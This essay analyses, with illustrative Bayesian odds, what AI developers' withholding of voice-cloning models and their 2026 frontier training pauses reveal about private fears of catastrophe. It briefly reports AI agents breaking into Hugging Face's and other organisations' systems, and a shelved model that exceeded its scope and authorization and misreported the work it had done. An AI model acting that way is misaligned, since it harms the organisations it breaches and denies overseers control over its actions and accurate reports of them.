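Suppose an observer initially gives the hypothesis a 30% probability, or odds of 3 to 7 (about 0.43). Suppose also that a company would withhold a voice model with a probability of 0.6 if the hypothesis is true and 0.5 if it is false. Seeing the company withhold the model then multiplies the odds by 1.2, to about 0.51, which raises the probability to 34%. Halting work on a frontier model, one of a company's most capable general-purpose systems, would be stronger evidence. If the probabilities of halting were 0.3 and 0.05, the odds would be multiplied by 6 and the probability would rise to 72%. These figures are illustrative,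 and nobody has measured the real ones.

| What the company does | Probability if the hypothesis is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Observer moves from 30% to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withholds a voice model | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 34% |
| Releases a voice model | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 26% |
| Halts a frontier model | 0.3 | 0.05 | 6 | 72% |
| Does not halt it | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 24% |

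A halt is rarer than a decision to withhold a voice cloner, whether or not the company has something alarming to hide. An observer can learn more from a halt because a company with nothing alarming to hide would almost never make one, whereas any company has reason to withhold a voice cloner for fear of fraud and embarrassment.

That second figure, 0.5, also limits how much the observer can infer. Even if every company with private evidence of catastrophe withheld its voice models, the ratio would be only 1 divided by 0.5, or 2, and the observer's estimate would reach only 46%. Someone who wants to draw a stronger conclusion from a withheld voice model has to argue that companies without such evidence would usually have released it. That is hard to argue for research models like Voicebox and VALL-E 2, because their developers gave up so little by withholding them.

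The table also implies that anyone who becomes more worried when a company withholds a voice model should become less worried when a company releases one. By 2026 xAI, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were all offering some form of voice cloning. Few people would take xAI's launch as a sign that its engineers had seen reassuring test results, and they have about as little reason to take a company's refusal to release a model as a sign that its engineers had seen alarming ones.

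### Four refusals in one news climate

Meta withheld Voicebox, Amazon withheld BASE TTS, Microsoft withheld VALL-E 2, and OpenAI withheld general access to Voice Engine's cloning. Each decision is weak evidence on its own, with a likelihood ratio of 1.2. If the four decisions were independent, an observer could multiply the ratios to get 1.2⁴, or about 2.1, which would raise a probability of 30% to 47%.

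The four refusals were probably far from independent. Amazon, OpenAI and Microsoft made their announcements between February and June 2024, an American election year, in the months after the fake Biden call. All the companies could read the same headlines and guess how politicians would react. If the election and the news climate led all of them to hold back, the four refusals count as one observation, and the observer should stay at 34%.

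A partial common cause does almost as much damage. Suppose there is an even chance that a shared influence settles all four decisions at once, and an even chance that each company decides alone. The probability of four refusals is then

0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.365

if the hypothesis is true, and

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.281

if it is false. The ratio is 1.3, and the observer reaches only 36%. Voicebox does add something, because Meta withheld it in June 2023, before the election year. But ElevenLabs' customers had already made news by cloning celebrities that January, so Meta had its own warning of what the press would write about.

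### The case that caution carries over

The figure of 0.6 is based on the assumption that worry about catastrophe makes a company slightly more likely to withhold a voice model. Most of the reasons to think so come from OpenAI, which tied its decision on Voice Engine to its general approach to AI safety. In the same announcement, it said it hoped the preview would motivate society to build resilience against "ever more convincing generative models", which include more than speech models. OpenAI later called its early voice prototype essential for its research on safety and alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend). It also described showing the prototype to policymakers as part of its "iterative deployment" framework, under which it introduces new capabilities gradually so that the company and the public can adapt.

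OpenAI published the language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019, long before Voice Engine. GPT-2 was weak by later standards, and its plausible misuses were things like fake news and spam. But a company that releases a weak model in stages learns who should review the decision, which outsiders to consult and how to watch for abuse, and it can use those lessons when a model is dangerous.

The methods do overlap. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for its most serious risks, lists several ways to argue that a dangerous model is safe enough to deploy. Two are that the people with access can be trusted and that monitoring will catch those who misuse the model before they do too much harm. OpenAI relied on chosen partners and monitoring for Voice Engine, and it still reviews customers who want to clone a voice from a recording. Staff who have run one restricted release presumably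 find the next one easier, and managers who have delayed a product for safety may be more willing to do so again.

Habits, people and procedures may well carry over, but we can infer little from this about any private evidence of severe risks. A company can practise careful releases because it thinks it might need them one day, and OpenAI openly says it thinks so. If outsiders learn from Voice Engine only that OpenAI considers severe risks possible, they could have learned that from the framework.

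Worry about catastrophe might make a company more willing to release a voice model. Its managers could decide that fraud is a distraction and assign their safety staff to more serious risks. They could also believe that the public will not prepare for powerful AI until it has encountered convincing fakes. Either view would push the ratio below 1, so withholding a model could be evidence for or against worry about catastrophe, depending on how worried managers think.

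### What OpenAI's safety rules leave out

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists the dangers the company considers catastrophic, and impersonation is not among them. The framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The FBI's total for all AI-related fraud reported in 2025 was $893 million, less than 1% of even $100 billion. Reported losses to distress scams were only about $5 million.

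The April 2025 version tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement (a system's ability to speed up AI research, including work on its own successors). To qualify, a risk must meet five criteria. There must be a plausible path to severe harm, a way to measure the capability, and a credible threat that is severe in the sense above. The harm must also be "net new", meaning that people could not have caused it at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

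Voice cloning easily meets the measurability criterion, since researchers have been scoring it for years, but it doesn't meet the severity criterion. It is also hard to call novel, because fraudsters were already using cloned voices in 2019, and banks and families can adapt to it. OpenAI credits Meta's Frontier AI Framework with informing OpenAI's five criteria, so Meta, which also withheld a voice model, was thinking along similar lines. Microsoft, too, didn't mention its rules for frontier models when explaining why it withheld its voice models.

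OpenAI's earlier framework came closer to covering voice cloning because it tracked persuasion. The blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* quotes the earlier framework's highest threshold for persuasion, a model whose content could convince "almost anyone" to act on a belief. A cloned voice could plausibly help a model do that, but OpenAI's 2024 tests of GPT-4o found that voice added little to the severe risks the company tracked.

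In 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from its safety framework. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported the change as a decision that mass manipulation and disinformation were no longer a critical risk. OpenAI explained that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It said it would handle them by investigating misuse and through its other policies, including a ban on using its products for political campaigning. Thezvi was unconvinced, and reported that OpenAI's own model o3, when asked to evaluate the argument, recommended restoring persuasion at least as a subject for research. He has a point, since a problem that society must help to solve can still be severe. But for understanding what a withheld voice model reveals, it matters more that OpenAI separated severe harms from other harms,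 and put voice fraud among the others, than whether it drew the line in the right place.

A second set of rules, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, exists to satisfy newer laws in California and the European Union and sets a much lower bar.

| | Preparedness Framework, 2025 version | Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | OpenAI's own rules for the most serious risks | Compliance with Californian and EU law |
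| Level of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, from a single incident |
| Dangers covered | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
| Impersonation | No category | No category, though election interference counts as harmful manipulation |

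The Biden call would fit the governance framework's description of harmful manipulation, since it was an attempt to interfere with an election. But it caused no deaths or billion-dollar losses. The framework also applies only to frontier models as the two laws define them, and OpenAI called Voice Engine a small model. OpenAI has defined tiers of capability for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but it has not worked out how to assess harmful manipulation. It calls its approach to that category "exploratory" and expects to rely more on monitoring after release than on tests beforehand.

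Cloned speech could fall within the catastrophic categories in one way, as part of a larger capability. OpenAI studies, but does not yet track, the ability of an AI system to carry out something like a cyberattack over a long period without human direction, "including successful social engineering attacks when needed". Social engineering means tricking people into giving away access, and an AI agent would be better at it if it could call a technician in his manager's voice. A developer concerned about this would have a reason to restrict voice cloning that goes well beyond fraud. OpenAI did not mention any such risk when it withheld Voice Engine in 2024, and in 2026 it was offering approved customers cloned voices in a model it advertised for telephone calls.

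### Voice and frontier models moved in opposite directions

The timing of OpenAI's decisions suggests that its caution about voices did not come from a general fear of AI, which should have made it careful with voice-cloning and flagship models at about the same time. In the spring of 2024 it withheld voice cloning and, about six weeks later, unveiled GPT-4o, its new flagship. In the autumn of 2026 it did roughly the reverse.

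On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, the highest in the Preparedness Framework. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Nine days later, OpenAI opened its newest voice model to software developers, who could apply to use it with custom voices. Later in September, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and by the end of the month had shelved an update, GPT-6.1 Astra. On 16 October, it let every API customer create voices from a written description. The pause was probably still in effect then, because Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported in mid-November that training had only recently resumed.

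This pattern is easier to explain if OpenAI judged each product by its own dangers, because a single level of fear would not produce it. By late 2026, the danger of voice cloning had become more manageable from OpenAI's point of view, since it had a consent check for voices and many competitors already sold cloning. The danger from its frontier models had grown, because they had become capable of breaking into other companies' computers.

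But the divergence does not prove that OpenAI lacks general caution. A careful company would also be stricter where it had no remedy than where it had one. Different teams probably made these decisions on different deadlines, so what looks like company policy may have been two groups of managers solving separate problems in the same month.

Comparing companies also can't settle whether caution about voice models is linked to caution about frontier models, because there are too few companies. Suppose five companies had faced both decisions, and two had been cautious in each. If the two kinds of caution were unrelated, the same two companies would still be cautious both times in one case out of ten, so even perfect agreement would be only modest evidence of a link. The real sample is worse. OpenAI withheld a voice cloner and paused frontier training. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models,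 also delayed training in 2026, but it is not among the five companies this report identifies as having withheld a media model. ElevenLabs, the best-known seller of cloned voices, has no comparable frontier model to halt.

### How much the pauses reveal

The halts of 2026 are better evidence about catastrophic risk than any withheld voice model, although most of them fall short of the sixfold ratio in the example. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards for successful actions. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it looked for more evidence that the models would behave as intended.

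OpenAI accepted setbacks to its research that it never faced with Voice Engine. It wrote of "great cost and delays" to that research, and estimated that a new monitoring system used about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitored. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a significant amount of work on Astra and on cyber capabilities was still suspended. The danger was also relevant to catastrophic risk, because the Preparedness Framework's Critical level includes a lone actor causing a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems.

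Some of OpenAI's reasons rested on evidence that outsiders could not check. It cited preliminary results for Astra, which it had not yet released, and "the signals we are seeing from upcoming model progress". Of these decisions, this one comes closest to fitting the hypothesis, because the company said that internal evidence had made it more worried. But it said so publicly, so there is less need to infer its worry from its conduct.

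Other reasons to pause were already public knowledge. In July OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts many of the world's open models. After that, almost any developer might have stopped to check its controls, whatever it privately believed about the future. Suppose that such a company would pause with a probability of 0.8 if the hypothesis is true and 0.5 if it is false. The likelihood ratio then falls from 6 to 1.6, and an observer who starts at 30% ends at 41% instead of 72%.

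As with the voice models, observers should not count several companies' pauses as independent judgments of risk. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that between July and September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. The companies were reacting to similar accidents and to one another's announcements, much as the developers of voice models had been reacting to the same election.

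OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is weaker evidence of concern about catastrophic risk than it first appears. According to Bloomberg, OpenAI said the model was not as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what kind of work it had done. An agent that exceeds its instructions could be an early sign of losing control over AI, but it is also a defective product that a company selling agents to businesses would want to fix anyway. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, less than two months later, so it gave up only one update and some weeks of sales.

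Releasing a model, as OpenAI did with the successor, does not prove that the developer considers it harmless. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), a Russian-language news report, says that OpenAI rated both of its new models Critical for cyberattacks, and that GPT-6.2 Astra was its first public model rated High for AI self-improvement. OpenAI put both on sale with extra monitoring and stricter filters. It evidently thinks it can responsibly sell a model that it judges capable of contributing to a catastrophe.

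On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. No incident prompted the delay, by the company's account. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, including some senior technical leaders. Amodei called six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. Taking staff off the next product is a real sacrifice, and it is harder to fake than a statement of concern.

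Yet WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, reports that the company's shares rose 15.9% that day, less than two weeks after its stock market debut. Other news may have contributed, and one day's trading is a poor guide to what a delay costs. But if caution improves a company's standing with investors, customers or regulators, a company with no private evidence of catastrophic risk has more reason to be cautious, and its caution is weaker evidence that it believes the risk is serious.

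Amodei also wrote that he believed it was possible to build AI safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it "ever came to believe differently". Taken at face value, this rules out the most extreme form of the hypothesis for Anthropic, that its chief executive has privately concluded that disaster is nearly certain. He could still think the risk is high by most people's standards. He has an obvious interest in sounding confident about his own product, but his statement is far more direct evidence of how he judges catastrophic risk than anything a company does with a voice cloner.

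### Work on fraud does not show indifference to catastrophe

A withheld voice model is weak evidence that a developer fears catastrophe, but the reasons given for withholding it don't show that the developer worries about scandals and ignores larger dangers. When OpenAI withheld Voice Engine, it wrote about elections, bank accounts and celebrities, which were the things a voice cloner could affect. A company very worried about biological weapons would probably have written much the same announcement.

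Developers who take catastrophic risk seriously and developers who don't both have good reasons to prevent fraud, so the two groups are about equally likely to withhold a model for that purpose. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework explicitly separates work on the gravest risks from other safety work. According to a footnote, the company's other safety measures address many harms below the framework's threshold, which was set high so that the gravest risks would get enough attention.

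Work on voice safeguards seems unlikely to have left OpenAI too few resources for its frontier-model precautions. The two could compete, because managers have limited time and a team that spends a month on a consent check cannot spend it on containing a dangerous agent. That would be a serious objection if voice safeguards took a lot of work, but OpenAI's checks on custom voices are fairly simple, whereas its precautions for frontier models in 2026 included rebuilding the environments in which it trains and tests them.

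OpenAI's wider release of voice tools in autumn 2026 is consistent with sincere concern about frontier models, because freezing an unrelated product during the pause would have done little for safety. If anything, outsiders would have more reason to suspect a developer of managing appearances if it restricted everything equally, because it would be treating a tool that might cost a family $5,000 the same as one that might break into a power station.

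### What a rival may take from a withheld voice model

A competitor with a similar model has a more practical problem than an outside observer does. The unilateralist's curse is a reason for it to defer when others have held back, but it then has to work out what their restraint is evidence of.

Developers' decisions to withhold voice-cloning models are some evidence about the risks of voice cloning itself. A developer that has tested its own model has heard how convincing it is and may have asked outsiders about their concerns. A rival that had planned to release a similar tool with only a checkbox as a safeguard should therefore reconsider its safeguards. But a decision to withhold a model does not show that every safeguard would be inadequate. OpenAI and Microsoft, two of the companies that withheld voice models, later sold voice cloning with consent checks. A rival that does the same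 is deferring to their judgment as much as one that releases nothing.

The same rival might also be deciding whether to train a more powerful general-purpose model. The withheld voice cloner should barely affect that choice, because the shift calculated on generous assumptions, from 30% to 34%, would seldom change anyone's decision. The rival would do better to ask what the other company did with its own frontier models, and why.

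Withholding a voice model would reveal more about a company's risk judgments if the company gave up a lot by doing so. If a company depended on voice products for most of its revenue and still refused to sell cloning, ordinary commercial caution would be a poor explanation. OpenAI only delayed a side business when it withheld Voice Engine. Anthropic may have given up more by delaying the first version of Claude. Amodei said in an interview in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that the company held it back for roughly six months because it was unsure of the model's safety properties. Anthropic was a start-up with no other product on the market, so it had a good deal to lose by waiting, but Amodei has a strong interest in this account being believed.

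How long a developer withholds a model can help show why, because temporary pressures fade. If a company cites an election as its reason and releases the model the month after the vote, the election probably was the reason. OpenAI kept recorded voices restricted for more than a year after the 2024 vote, which suggests a lasting concern about impersonation, or legal advice that still applied after the campaign. A model that stays private for many years is harder to interpret because the developer may have moved on to other work, as seems possible with Voicebox.

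Restraint without publicity would be stronger evidence than an announcement, because the company would earn no praise for it, but rivals would not know about it at the time. They could learn of it later from former employees, court documents or outside evaluators, who are beginning to gain access to companies' internal information. In 2026, researchers from METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. They estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A competitor can learn more about Anthropic from that figure than from any products it might have declined to release.

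A company's reasons for withholding a model may matter most. If it acted because of a widely reported robocall, its rivals already have that evidence and should not count it twice. The decision gives them new evidence only if the company acted on facts they lack, such as tests in which its voice clones got past a bank's voice check. OpenAI scaled back Voice Engine because of private feedback, which was information of this kind, but its rivals could do little with it without the details.

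A company that wants its rivals to share its caution can publish what it knows. In late 2026 OpenAI released internal measurements of how well its models since GPT-3.5 predict a fixed sample of company code. The measure is called log-perplexity, and lower scores are better. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the point at which models began consistently solving long-standing open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that the figures would show competitors where the company stood, and proposed that developers agree on limits based on such measures. Rivals can examine published scores more closely than a company's unexplained unease, though scores from different companies may be hard to compare because companies train on different data and divide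 text into units differently.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's announcement, complains that OpenAI makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. It says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and calls for shared rules so that cautious companies do not fall behind. Because OpenAI was arguing for rules that would bind its competitors, it had a motive to describe its own sacrifice as large. But its complaint also fairly describes its rival's problem, because each developer is trying to infer the others' views from decisions that they made for several reasons at once.

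For frontier models, OpenAI has at least told competitors how their releases might affect its own. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, but only if this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. A developer tempted to release first can therefore see that doing so might weaken OpenAI's safeguards.

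OpenAI has published no such rule for voice cloning. When it opened Custom Voices to eligible customers in December 2025, it did not say whether it had lowered its standard because of competitors' products or developed safeguards that met the standard. A rival that had held back since 2024 in deference to OpenAI would have needed to know this, because the release would have shown that OpenAI considered a consent check good enough only if the safeguards had met the original standard.
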